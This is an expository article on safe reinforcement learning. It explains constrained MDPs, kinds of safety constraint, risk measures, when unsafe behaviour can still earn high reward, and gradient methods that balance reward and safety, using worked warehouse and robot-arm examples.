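# Safe reinforcement learning when unsafe behaviour can earn high reward

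## Reward, cost and constraint in sequential decisions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. After each decision the agent receives a number, called the reward, and training changes its behaviour so that it collects more reward over time. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to play games, control robots, cool data centres and fine-tune language models.

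Safe reinforcement learning adds limits on harm to reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) defines the field's goal as achieving high total reward while satisfying safety constraints in both training and deployment. Safety and reward agree when a delivery robot must stay upright to complete its deliveries, but they conflict when a driver can arrive sooner by speeding. Whether a single reward number can serve both demands depends on how they relate in the task, and stating that question precisely requires some formal vocabulary.

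### The Markov decision process

The usual model is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each time step, the agent is in a state, which describes everything about the situation that affects what happens next, and it picks an action. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. Each transition brings a reward r. The agent follows a policy π, which sets the probability of each action in each state. One run from start to finish is an episode.

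The return is the total reward that a policy collects, usually with later rewards scaled down by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Counting steps from t = 0, a reward at step t has γ^t times its face value. Chance makes the total vary from episode to episode, so one compares policies by their average:

J_r(π) = E_π[ Σ γ^t r_t ]

Here Σ sums over the steps of an episode, and E_π averages over the episodes that policy π could produce. Without constraints, the agent's task is to find the policy with the highest J_r(π).

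A warehouse robot has one parcel to deliver. It earns a reward of 10 when the parcel arrives and nothing otherwise, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The long corridor takes four steps, for a return of 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29, and the short aisle takes two, for a return of 0.9 × 10 = 9.

In one episode out of a hundred, though, a worker is standing in the aisle. The robot can wait one step for the worker to leave, which lowers that episode's return to 0.9² × 10 = 8.1, or it can drive on, hit the worker and deliver on time. A policy that takes the aisle and waits when a worker is there earns 0.99 × 9 + 0.01 × 8.1 = 8.991 on average. A policy that always drives on earns 9, because the reward depends only on delivering parcels and includes no penalty for injuries.

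### Adding a cost and a budget

A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, adds a second signal next to the reward. The cost c records unsafe events or exposure to danger; in the warehouse it is 1 for a collision and 0 for anything else. The designer also sets a budget, κ, and the problem becomes:

maximise J_r(π) over all policies π, subject to J_c(π) ≤ κ

J_r(π) is the expected return, as before. J_c(π) is the expected total cost, computed like the return but from c instead of r. The budget κ is the largest expected total cost the constraint allows, in the same units as c. Safety is −J_c(π), so a policy with a lower expected total cost is safer.

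A policy π is feasible if J_c(π) ≤ κ. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) defines the optimal policy as a feasible policy with the highest return among all feasible policies. An infeasible policy therefore cannot be optimal, however high its return. A problem can have several costs, each with its own limit, and it has a solution only if some policy stays within every limit.

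Formulations differ in how they discount cost. Liu and colleagues use the same discount factor γ for reward and cost, while Wachi, Shen and Sui, in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give cost its own. With a factor of 0.9, a collision at t = 10 counts for about a third as much as one at the start, yet there seems to be little reason to treat a later injury as less serious. The warehouse example therefore counts every collision in full.

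| Policy | Return | Expected total cost | Feasible if κ = 0.02 | Feasible if κ = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aisle, always drive on | 9 | 0.01 | yes | no |
| Aisle, toss a fair coin if a worker is there | 8.9955 | 0.005 | yes | yes |
| Aisle, always wait for the worker | 8.991 | 0 | yes | yes |
| Corridor | 7.29 | 0 | yes | yes |

With a budget of 0.02, all four policies are feasible, and the solution of the CMDP is to drive on. With a budget of 0.005, driving on is no longer feasible, and the solution is to toss the coin, which uses exactly the permitted 0.005 and earns slightly more return than waiting. Waiting is the best choice only when the budget is zero. More generally, Kushwaha and colleagues credit Altman with showing that a CMDP with finitely many states has an optimal policy that follows the same rule at every step, and that this rule may have to randomise between actions.

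In the standard treatment, Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), a single controller has several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput, and minimises one cost subject to upper bounds on the others. Safe reinforcement learning adopted this separation between the quantity to optimise and the quantities to constrain, but maximises a reward instead of minimising a cost.

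### Three kinds of constraint

"The policy satisfies the safety constraint" can mean quite different things, depending on what the designer has chosen to limit.

The CMDP above constrains expected total cost, which is an average over episodes, so low-cost episodes can offset high-cost ones.

A chance constraint limits the probability that anything unsafe happens during an episode:

P_π(the episode contains at least one unsafe state) ≤ δ

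Kushwaha and colleagues give the examples of a spacecraft that may crash while docking and a legged robot that may fall, each with a small acceptable risk δ.

An every-state constraint applies to each step separately and leaves no room for averaging:

P_π(c_t ≤ ξ) = 1 for every step t

The threshold ξ is now a limit on the cost of a single step, and the policy must stay within it with probability 1. Examples include altitude limits for a drone and torque limits on a robot arm, where one breach can ruin the hardware.

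If an episode can contain at most one unsafe event, with a cost of 1 and no discount, the expected total cost equals the probability of that event, so the first two constraints are equivalent. They differ when events can repeat within an episode. Suppose one policy causes one unsafe event in half of its episodes, and another causes fifty in one episode out of a hundred. Both average 0.5 unsafe events per episode, but the probability that an episode contains at least one is 50% for the first policy and 1% for the second.

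The probability of at least one breach cannot exceed the expected number of breaches, so keeping the expected number at or below δ also keeps the probability at or below δ. Wachi and colleagues call this a conservative approximation. It is safe but excludes some policies that would meet the chance constraint. Researchers accept this because chance constraints are hard to handle directly.

In the warehouse example, a policy can keep the average cost within budget without guaranteeing safety. With a budget of 0.02, the optimal policy of the CMDP is to always drive on. Its expected total cost is 0.01, half the budget, and it also meets a chance constraint with δ = 0.02. It fails the every-state constraint with ξ = 0 because one episode in a hundred contains a step with a cost of 1. Over a hundred deliveries, the probability of at least one collision is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

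In *Uniformly Safe RL with Objective Suppression for Multi-Constraint Safety-Critical Applications*, Zhou, Booher and colleagues (2024) raise this objection with self-driving cars in mind. They argue that a limit on the average leaves room for dangerous behaviour in states that the policy seldom visits, so they limit the expected future cost from every state and action that the policy can reach, not only from the start. The robot's expected future cost is 0.01 from the depot but 1 from the aisle when a worker is ahead and the robot is about to drive on, so the policy violates any such limit below 1.

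They deliberately avoid imposing a rule on states alone. When two cars have to negotiate a narrow passage, entering is always riskier than yielding, because neither driver can be sure what the other will do. A rule that bans risky states would therefore keep the car from ever entering, while a limit on expected future cost lets it enter and learn to negotiate. This seems a fair point against applying the strictest constraint everywhere. Wachi and colleagues likewise note that constraints which must hold with probability 1 usually reduce reward.

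Resources that can run out need another kind of constraint, in which the running total of cost must never exceed the budget. McMahan and Zhu (2023) study this case in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, using the example of fuel, with consumption as the cost and the tank's capacity as the budget. Suppose the tank holds 40 litres and a route needs 20 litres on half of all days and 60 on the other half. The route satisfies a constraint on expected cost because the average is 40 litres, but the car runs out of fuel on half of all days.

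McMahan and Zhu prove that a policy which is optimal under an expected-cost or chance constraint can violate an anytime constraint by an arbitrarily large amount. Shrinking the budget does not fix this, because the resulting policy's return can be arbitrarily far below the best. A good policy has to take into account the cost accumulated so far, or else it must be too cautious or risk violating the constraint.

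Most of the field still works with expected total cost, partly because it is mathematically convenient. Expected cost has the same form as expected return, so the tools for estimating and improving one also work for the other. These include methods that multiply the cost by a weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, and combine it with the reward. Altman also showed that for finitely many states the problem reduces to a linear program, which computers solve efficiently at moderate sizes. By contrast, McMahan and Zhu show that the anytime version is NP-hard even with one state and two actions, because it contains the knapsack problem of packing the most valuable items under a weight limit. No known method solves every instance of that problem quickly.

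But sometimes the average is what matters. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a vehicle with an anytime constraint on fuel, an expected-cost constraint on carbon dioxide and a chance constraint on wear and tear. Limiting average emissions makes sense because a clean trip makes up for a dirty one, but injuries don't offset each other in that way. Kushwaha and colleagues assume expected total cost unless they state otherwise, and an unqualified claim that an algorithm "satisfies the constraint" probably means that it does so on average.

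### Safety of the trained policy and safety during training

An agent that learns by trial and error will try some unsafe actions, so it matters whether the constraint must hold during training. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) uses the term "safe deployment" where only the final policy must satisfy the constraint, and "safe exploration" where the constraint must hold throughout training.

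Suppose the warehouse robot starts untrained and makes 2,000 practice deliveries. It picks the aisle half the time, and when it meets a worker there, it drives on half the time. It will enter the aisle about 1,000 times, meet a worker about 10 times and hit about 5 of them. If it then settles on waiting, the trained policy has an expected cost of zero and meets every constraint in this section, even though the robot hit about five workers during training.

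Those collisions hurt nobody in a simulator, and Ray, Achiam and Amodei observe in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that most training takes place in simulation. They expect this to change because some things, such as human behaviour, are hard to simulate well. OpenAI released *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of test environments for this problem, with the ambition of a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having any.

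*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* (2020) aims to train an agent without any constraint violations. It contrasts this with methods based on constrained Markov decision processes (CMDPs), which reach a nearly feasible policy but violate the constraint during training. However, *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) states that in deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network represents the policy, there is typically no way to guarantee that the agent never runs an infeasible policy while it learns. Evaluations should therefore measure both the total violations during training and the expected violations of the final policy.

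Algorithms that limit cost at every step tend to guarantee safety during training more often than those that limit expected total cost. Wachi and colleagues list eighteen algorithms that learn by acting in the environment under a constraint on expected total cost. One has a theoretical guarantee of safety during training, five have a guarantee only for the final policy, and twelve, including several of the best known, have neither. Of the eight algorithms they list with a fixed limit on every step, seven have a guarantee during training. This pattern makes sense because someone who cannot tolerate a single unsafe step is unlikely to tolerate one during training.

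In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded decisions and takes no actions until training is over, so training puts nobody at risk. But it needs enough data, and the trained policy must still satisfy its constraint once it starts to act.

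## The assumption that unsafe actions earn little reward

The claim that unsafe actions earn little reward can describe either the task itself or a choice by the designer. A racing car that leaves the track loses time, so a reward for fast laps already discourages crashing. A designer can also subtract a penalty from the reward when something unsafe happens. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) uses such a penalty, replacing the reward in every unsafe state with a negative constant.

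The assumption is false in the warehouse task, where driving on earns slightly more than waiting for the worker. A designer could add a penalty for each collision, but only after noticing that the reward leaves collisions out. According to the reward hypothesis, which *ROSARL* (2023) adopts, a single reward can express any goal. Even if that is true, a given task may still give high reward for unsafe behaviour.

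If a task reliably gave less reward for unsafe behaviour, ordinary reinforcement learning would produce safe policies without a penalty or a budget.

### Danger as negative reward

In *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2021) study how an agent can learn in an unfamiliar environment without taking dangerous actions. The agent knows all rewards in advance. They lie between −1 and 1, and a negative reward means that the action is dangerous in that state. The researchers say in a footnote that they combined the safety and reward functions for convenience, and that the method extends easily to separate ones.

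Some actions are dangerous only because of what follows. A tightrope walker who loses balance may receive zero reward at that moment and a negative reward on hitting the ground. Roderick and colleagues therefore look for a safe set, a collection of states and actions that have no negative rewards and within which the agent can stay forever, however random transitions turn out.

A negative reward on a dangerous step does not guarantee a low return. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and a climber can take either a dangerous shortcut, which gives a reward of −0.2 now and 1 at the next step, or a safe path, which gives 0 for four steps and then 1. The shortcut returns −0.2 + 0.9 = 0.7, and the safe path returns 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. The agent can learn from the reward which actions are dangerous, but ruling them out takes a constraint. Roderick and colleagues compare their agent with the best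 policy that stays inside the safe set, because the best policy overall might leave it.

The assumption is most natural when the accident is also a failure at the task. García and Fernández (2012), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, train agents to park a car, balance a pole, hover a helicopter and run a simulated business. The accidents are crashes, a fallen pole and bankruptcy. They describe a helicopter crash as incurring "catastrophic negative reward", and it is hard to think of a sensible reward function for hovering that would give a high reward for crashing. However, they define an error state without reference to reward, as any state that ends the episode with damage or injury to the agent, the learning system or anything outside them.

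When an accident ends the episode, the agent also loses the reward it would have earned later. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (Geibel and Wysotzki, 2005) gives an example where this implicit penalty is too weak. An agent moves around a six-by-six grid and earns a reward of 1 for reaching either of two goals. Eleven squares along two edges are error states, which end the episode with no reward. Each move has a 0.21 probability of going in the wrong direction, and one of the goals is next to the error states.

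Geibel and Wysotzki tested policies in a grid world where the probability of ending in an error state was to be at most 0.13 from any non-error square. The safest policy stayed within that limit from every square and had an average return of 0.442. The policy that maximised return averaged 0.46 but exceeded the limit from two squares. Because of discounting, a nearby goal can be worth more than a distant one even when the route to it is riskier.

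### When cost is reward with the sign changed

There is a special case in which maximising return does guarantee safety. Suppose that at every step the cost is a constant minus a positive multiple of the reward:

c_t = k − α r_t, with α > 0

Suppose also that reward and cost have the same discount factor γ < 1 and that the steps go on forever. Then the expected total cost of any policy π is

J_c(π) = E_π[ Σ γ^t (k − α r_t) ] = k Σ γ^t − α E_π[ Σ γ^t r_t ] = k/(1 − γ) − α J_r(π)

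because 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). The term k/(1 − γ) is the same for every policy, so the constraint J_c(π) ≤ κ holds exactly when

J_r(π) ≥ (k/(1 − γ) − κ) / α

The safety constraint has become a minimum return that a policy must reach. If any policy reaches it, every policy that maximises return does too, since its return is at least as high. Ordinary reinforcement learning therefore solves the constrained problem whenever a solution exists.

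With c = 1 − r and γ = 0.9, for example, the expected total cost is 10 minus the return, so a budget of 4 requires a return of at least 6. If the best policy has a return of 7, its cost is 3, so it is feasible.

The proof fails if episodes can end at different times, because the constant k then adds up over more steps for some policies than for others. With c = 1 − r again and no discounting, a policy that finishes in two steps with a reward of 0.5 at each has a return of 1 and a cost of 1. A policy that takes ten steps with a reward of 0.3 at each has a return of 3 and a cost of 7, so it earns a higher return but is less safe.

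The proof also fails if reward and cost are discounted differently. For example, the designer might discount reward with γ = 0.9 but leave cost undiscounted, where each step's cost is 1 minus its reward. Over two steps, rewards of 1 and 0 then give a higher return than rewards of 0.2 and 0.85 (1 against 0.965), but also a higher total cost (1 against 0.95).

Few safety costs have this form. In the warehouse, an ordinary step has a reward of 0 and a cost of 0, so k must be 0. A safe delivery has a reward of 10 and a cost of 0, so α must then be 0 too.

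### Risk measured from the return

Another approach keeps the single reward but looks at more than its average total. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes these risk-sensitive criteria as better at preventing rare, catastrophic events than expected total reward. According to Geibel and Wysotzki, most of these criteria concern either the variance of the return or its worst outcomes.

Write R for the return of a single episode. Its variance is the average squared distance from the mean:

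Var(R) = E[ (R − E[R])² ]

A designer can subtract a multiple of the return's variance from its expected value, or cap the variance. *Policy Gradients with Variance Related Risk Criteria* (2012) uses a cap in an experiment that maximises total reward while keeping its variance below 20. A drawback of both methods is that they discourage unusually high returns as well as unusually low ones. *Replay For Safety* (2021) points out that a policy with an exceptionally good start might then seek low rewards to keep the variance of the total down.

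Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level q is the average return over the worst fraction q of episodes. With q = 0.1 and a thousand episodes, it is the average of the hundred lowest returns. *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019) reports that CVaR is gaining popularity in engineering and finance, and that maximising the single worst outcome instead can make policies overly pessimistic.

A hypothetical factory can be run in four ways. Running the furnace hot returns 10 in 95% of episodes, but in the other 5% the furnace fails and the return is −10. Running it cool always returns 8. Dumping untreated waste in a river always returns 10 but makes people downstream ill. Treating the waste harms nobody and returns 6 or 8 with equal probability, depending on how often the filters clog.

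| Policy | Expected return | Variance | CVaR at q = 0.1 | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the furnace hot | 9 | 19 | 0 | no |
| Run the furnace cool | 8 | 0 | 8 | no |
| Dump the waste | 10 | 0 | 10 | yes |
| Treat the waste | 7 | 1 | 6 | no |

Both measures work for the furnace. Running it hot gives a higher expected return, but running it cool is better under CVaR and under the expected return minus a tenth of the variance (8 against 7.1).

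In the waste example, both measures favour dumping over treatment. Dumping has a lower variance, and its worst episode earns more than the best episode with treatment, so it also has a higher expected return and a better CVaR at every level q. Changing the weight on variance or the level q does not change the ranking. R does not include the illness downstream, so no statistic calculated from R can reflect it.

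Geibel and Wysotzki found the same problem in a simulated chemical plant. The agent controls the outflow of a tank that feeds a distillation column. The column works best at an outflow of 0.8, so the reward is minus the squared difference from 0.8. The tank's level must also stay between 0.25 and 0.75 for sixteen steps while random amounts flow in. A breach ends the run but adds no penalty to the reward.

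A controller that always chooses 0.8 gets the highest possible return, exactly 0, in every run, so its return has zero variance and its worst case is also optimal. But with average inflows, the level rises from 0.4 to 0.74 in the first four steps. Under the experiment's inflow distribution, the level is above the limit after the fourth step in about 30% of runs.

Geibel and Wysotzki tried an existing risk-sensitive algorithm on this task, with a parameter that is supposed to move the agent from seeking risk to avoiding it. The algorithm found the constant outflow, and changing the parameter had no real effect on what it learned. Their own method, which estimates the probability of a breach from a separate signal, traded return for safety. Its total squared deviation averaged about 0.008 when the permitted breach probability was 20%, and rose to 0.02 when it was 10%.

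They also give a reason not to put every danger into the return. If the return measures the yield of a plant that might explode, they find it inappropriate for it to also account for explosions that could kill people. They instead define risk as the probability of entering an error state, which makes their problem a constrained one with a separate safety signal.

Variance and CVaR can still guard against rare accidents that reduce reward, and they may be enough for an investor who cares only about money.

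### How common the assumption is

*Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 72 papers from January 2017 to August 2022 and identified 178 risk factors, meaning dangerous or undesirable features of the environment. It classed 36 as hazardous states, 32 as states that end the task in failure, 20 as constraints, 16 as costs and only 10 as variance, in which the immediate reward for an action is random. Constrained optimisation was the most common approach, used in 18 papers, and no paper optimised the worst case.

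So these more recent papers do not share the focus on variance and worst outcomes that Geibel and Wysotzki described. But the counts do not show how many papers assume that unsafe behaviour earns little reward, because a hazardous state may or may not carry a negative reward, and a method that weighs return against risk may calculate the risk from the return or from something else.

In 148 of the 178 cases in the review, the risk was mainly to the agent itself. Only 10 mainly affected other people, robots or agents, and 20 affected objects or the environment. This probably explains much of the assumption's appeal, since an agent that wrecks itself usually stops earning reward. The cases are much weaker evidence that the assumption holds for harm to bystanders, which can occur without reducing the agent's reward.

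Villalobos-Arias and colleagues make lower reward part of their definition of risk. They score each transition by its reward plus the value of the state it leads to. A bad outcome counts as a risk factor if the same action could have led to something with a higher score, or if the bad outcome scores below a threshold and the agent has not explored it enough.

If the warehouse robot drives on with a worker directly ahead, a collision is certain, so the action has no better possible result. The robot still delivers on time and earns the full reward, so the collision isn't a risk factor under any threshold that an ordinary delivery passes. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues write that harm to an entity that matters to the agent should reduce the score, but in this example someone would have to add that reduction.

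Still, the assumption is not standard across safe reinforcement learning. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) includes a definition that does not mention reward, in which people label states as safe or unsafe and an agent is safe if it never reaches an unsafe one. Wachi and colleagues build their whole survey around constrained formulations. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) describes constrained methods as placing hard limits on cumulative costs. The definition of a CMDP does not require costly actions to earn less reward.

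*AlwaysSafe* (Simão, Jansen and Spaan, 2021) describes the cost in a CMDP as an independent signal that separates safety from reward. It tests its algorithm both where the cost and reward signals agree and where they conflict.

Their running example has one state where the unsafe action earns the reward and one where it doesn't. In state X, action a has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, while action b has neither. In state Y, action a has a cost of 1 and no reward, while b has a reward of 1 and no cost. An agent that maximises return safely chooses b in Y, but in X it chooses a and incurs the cost every time. If the agent reaches X in half of all episodes and the cost budget is 0.1, the optimal policy chooses a there with probability 0.1/0.5, or one time in five.

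## Three relations between safety and return

In Simão, Jansen and Spaan's two-state example, the unsafe action earns the reward in one state and nothing in the other. The correlation between safety and return in that task therefore depends on how often the agent visits each state. A claim that the two are correlated is incomplete without a description of what varies and how often each case occurs.

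### Covariance under a stated distribution

Let ρ be a probability distribution over the cases under comparison, and let r and c be the reward and cost of a case. Safety is minus cost, so the relevant quantity is the covariance of r with −c:

Cov_ρ(r, −c) = E_ρ[r] E_ρ[c] − E_ρ[r c]

Safety and return are correlated if this number is positive, uncorrelated if it is zero and anti-correlated if it is negative. A positive covariance between reward and cost therefore means that safety and return are anti-correlated. Dividing the covariance by the standard deviations of r and c gives the correlation coefficient, which has the same sign and lies between −1 and 1.

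The cases can be single steps, whole episodes or policies.

| Level | What varies | Quantities compared | Distribution to state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | state and action | reward and minus cost of the step | how often a named policy visits each pair |
| Episodes | the whole run | total reward and minus total cost | the runs that a named policy produces |
| Policies | the policy | J_r(π) and −J_c(π) | the weight on each policy |

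For steps, the usual distribution is the occupancy measure, which Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define as

ρ_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γ^t P_π(s_t = s, a_t = a)

The distribution ρ gives the discounted share of time that policy π spends taking action a in state s. The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1 when steps go on forever. Expected return is then E_ρ[r]/(1 − γ), and expected total cost is E_ρ[c]/(1 − γ). These depend only on the averages of r and c, whereas the covariance of r and c also depends on E_ρ[r c]. Two policies with the same return and cost can therefore have different covariances, and the covariance across a policy's steps does not determine whether it is within budget.

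There is no standard distribution over policies, so someone has to choose which ones to compare. Among the three aisle policies in the warehouse, every gain in return comes with a proportional rise in expected cost, so safety and return are perfectly anti-correlated when the three policies are weighted equally.

### A choice between three actions

Suppose an agent chooses once among a cautious, a moderate and an aggressive action, and then the episode ends. It picks each action with probability 1/3.

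| Relation | Rewards (cautious, moderate, aggressive) | Costs | Cov(r, −c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated | 10, 6, 2 | 0, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Anti-correlated | 2, 6, 10 | 0, 0.2, 0.6 | −0.8 |
| Uncorrelated | 6, 10, 6 | 0, 0.3, 0.6 | 0 |

In the correlated task, the average reward is 6 and the average cost is 0.8/3, so their product is 1.6. The average of reward times cost is (0 + 1.2 + 1.2)/3 = 0.8, and the covariance is 1.6 − 0.8 = 0.8.

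An agent that maximises return picks the cautious action in the correlated task and the aggressive one in the anti-correlated task. In the uncorrelated task it picks the moderate action, which has a cost of 0.3. If the budget is 0.1, the agent exceeds it even though the covariance is zero.

Return can depend on risk even when their covariance is zero, because covariance only measures a straight-line trend. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe a robot that has to reach a rock on the far side of a pond. The shortest path is the riskiest, but an overly cautious robot never reaches the rock. If falling in ends the run, the highest return probably comes at a moderate level of risk, as in the uncorrelated task.

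The covariance changes with the agent's behaviour even when the task stays the same. If the agent in the uncorrelated task splits its choices evenly between cautious and moderate, the covariance is 8 × 0.15 − 1.5 = −0.3, so safety and return are anti-correlated. If it instead splits them evenly between moderate and aggressive, the covariance is 8 × 0.45 − 3.3 = 0.3, so they are correlated. An agent that always picks the same action has a covariance of zero in all three tasks, because neither safety nor return varies.

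### When steps, episodes and policies disagree

Suppose every step of a task gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 0.1. Since neither varies, their covariance across steps is zero. But if some episodes last 10 steps and others 100, the short ones have an undiscounted return of 10 and a total cost of 1, and the long ones have 100 and 10. Total cost is always a tenth of return, so safety and return are perfectly anti-correlated across episodes. If the agent can end an episode early, the same holds across policies that stop at different times.

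Safety and return can also be positively correlated across a policy's episodes but negatively correlated across policies. Suppose a delivery van has a slow policy, which earns 5 per trip and crashes on 1% of trips, and a fast one, which earns 10 and crashes on 10%. A crash has a cost of 1 and reduces the reward for that trip by 2. Under either policy, trips without a crash earn more, so safety and return are positively correlated across its episodes. The correlation across the two policies is negative because the fast one has both a higher expected return (9.8 against 4.98) and a higher expected cost (0.1 against 0.01).

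If we pooled equal numbers of trips from both policies, we would see almost no relation between safety and return. The pooled covariance is the average covariance within the policies (0.0999) plus the covariance between their averages (−0.1085), or about −0.009.

Training selects between policies, so the comparison between policies matters most for predicting what training will do. Records from a single policy can mislead. In the fast van's records, crashes reduce reward, but an agent that maximises return would still choose the fast policy over the slow one.

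### Conflict between gradients

Training usually changes a policy in small steps, so each update depends on how return and safety vary among policies close to the current one. Let θ be the policy's parameters, such as the weights of a neural network. The gradient of return, g_r, is the direction of change in θ that raises J_r fastest. The gradient of safety, g_s, is the direction that raises −J_c fastest, which is the opposite of the cost gradient.

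A small step of size η in direction v changes return by about η (g_r · v) and safety by about η (g_s · v), where the dot is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries. The angle ψ between the two gradients satisfies

cos ψ = (g_r · g_s) / (|g_r| |g_s|)

This angle gives a local version of the correlation between policies. Suppose every entry of θ receives a small, independent random change with variance σ². To a first approximation, the covariance of return and safety across the resulting policies is σ² (g_r · g_s), and their correlation coefficient is cos ψ. Locally, return and safety are therefore positively correlated when the angle is below 90°, uncorrelated at 90°, and negatively correlated above 90°, when researchers say that the gradients conflict.

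In the three-action example, suppose the policy has one adjustable score per action and uses a softmax to turn the scores into probabilities. When all three probabilities are equal, the angle is about 11° in the correlated task, 169° in the anti-correlated task and 90° in the uncorrelated task.

Gu, Sel and colleagues (2024), in *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build a training method on this angle. Up to 90°, it averages the two gradients. Above 90°, it first removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other:

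g_r⁺ = g_r − (g_r · g_s / |g_s|²) g_s

g_s⁺ = g_s − (g_s · g_r / |g_r|²) g_r

It then averages g_r⁺ and g_s⁺. For example, if a policy has two parameters, with g_r = (4, 0) and g_s = (−1, 1), the angle between them is 135°. The formulas give g_r⁺ = (2, 2) and g_s⁺ = (0, 1), which average to (1, 1.5). The table compares this update with some alternatives, using first-order changes per unit of step size.

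| Update | Direction | Change in return | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return gradient only | (4, 0) | +16 | +4 |
| Plain average | (1.5, 0.5) | +6 | +1 |
| Average after both removals | (1, 1.5) | +4 | −0.5 |
| Return gradient after removal | (2, 2) | +8 | 0 |
| Safety gradient only | (−1, 1) | −4 | −2 |

The plain average makes the policy less safe because the return gradient is much longer than the safety gradient. Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, work out which weights avoid this. With weight λ on g_r, weight 1 − λ on g_s and k = −(g_r · g_s), both return and safety improve only if

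k / (|g_r|² + k) < λ < |g_s|² / (|g_s|² + k)

In this example, λ must lie between 0.2 and 1/3. The range shifts during training, so a fixed weight that works at one update can fail at another.

Gu and colleagues use the combined update only when cost is near the budget. Their method follows the safety gradient alone when cost is well above the budget, and the return gradient alone when cost is well below it. In one simulated task, a one-legged robot earns reward for running fast and incurs a cost for exceeding a speed limit. The method stayed safe on this task and earned more reward than three rival methods, two of which struggled to stay safe.

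That task has a built-in conflict because the reward encourages speed and the cost discourages it. In their own benchmark, Gu and colleagues also consider whether the robot falls or moves its joints too far. A fallen robot makes little progress, so avoiding falls probably improves return as well as safety.

Later work applies the idea in other settings. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) uses the same 90° test in offline reinforcement learning. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) checks for conflicts between the gradients with respect to the action while the agent explores.

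Hao and colleagues keep the two removals but give the longer gradient a smaller weight so that it doesn't dominate. They prove that one sufficiently small step then raises return and lowers risk whenever the gradients are between 90° and 180° apart. They measure risk on a scale from 0 to 1, rather than as expected total cost, and it is zero only when the policy never leaves the safe states.

The proof assumes exact gradients, but real training estimates them from samples. When the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, at 180°, no small step along them improves both safety and return, so the method follows only the risk gradient when the angle is close to 180°.

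When safety and return conflict, a policy within its budget can also trade some safety for return. Fan and colleagues use this trade in a method that raises return without changing cost, as in the fourth row of the table, and also moves cost towards the budget from either side. By design, the method therefore increases cost when it is below the budget. In the example, each extra unit of cost adds about 2 units of return. This trade is hard to justify when cost is a count of injuries.

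A local conflict between safety and return can also keep an agent from finding a policy that is both safe and rewarding. In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) construct a task in which the agent can enter a second state, where one action is risky and the other is safe. The best zero-cost policy enters that state and takes the safe action, for a return of γ. But an untrained agent sometimes takes the risky action there, so entering raises its expected cost.

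When no nearby policy meets the constraint, Constrained Policy Optimization reduces cost as fast as it can, regardless of return. In this task, it never raises the probability of entering above its initial value. If that value is 0.5 and γ = 0.9, its return never exceeds 0.45, although a safe policy could earn 0.9.

Wagner and colleagues instead require each update to achieve only a fixed fraction of the largest cost reduction it could make, which lets the policy learn the safe action first. An idealised version of the method converges to the highest return among zero-cost policies when there are finitely many states and actions. The practical version has a weaker guarantee. A small enough step lowers cost whenever the cost gradient is not zero, but the proof that return does not fall applies only when the cost-reducing step is within 90° of the return gradient.

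### Task progress and collisions in a robot arm

*SafeDojo* (2026) provides data on both directions of the relation. It trains vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Training takes place in video predicted by a learned model of the environment, with a reward for task progress and a separate cost for touching an obstacle. The paper separates them because a robot can make progress while touching the obstacle, or avoid it and still fail the task.

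The main tests use sixteen simulated tasks in which an arm moves household objects past an obstacle near the target. All the methods start from the same policy, already trained on collision-free demonstrations. One method, AEGIS, adds a safety filter that changes unsafe actions before the arm carries them out.

| Policy | Episodes that complete the task | Episodes without a collision |
|---|---|---|
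| Starting policy | 52.1% | 63.9% |
| Starting policy with AEGIS | 32.4% | 81.5% |
| After SafeDojo training | 64.5% | 72.8% |

Adding the AEGIS filter to the starting policy made it safer but less successful, while SafeDojo training made it both safer and more successful. In one task, placing a mug and a pudding, the policy with AEGIS avoided every collision but never completed the task.

The relation also varies between tasks for the same policy. When the SafeDojo policy had to put orange juice in a basket, it succeeded in 78% of the episodes without a collision and 14% of the episodes with a collision. With a carton of milk, it succeeded in 86% of the episodes without a collision and all of the episodes with a collision. The covariance of success and collision avoidance is 0.56 − 0.60 × 0.72, or about 0.13, for the juice and 0.60 − 0.90 × 0.70 = −0.03 for the milk. The negative covariance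 could easily be due to chance, because the published percentages suggest fifty episodes per task, which would mean only five failures with the milk.

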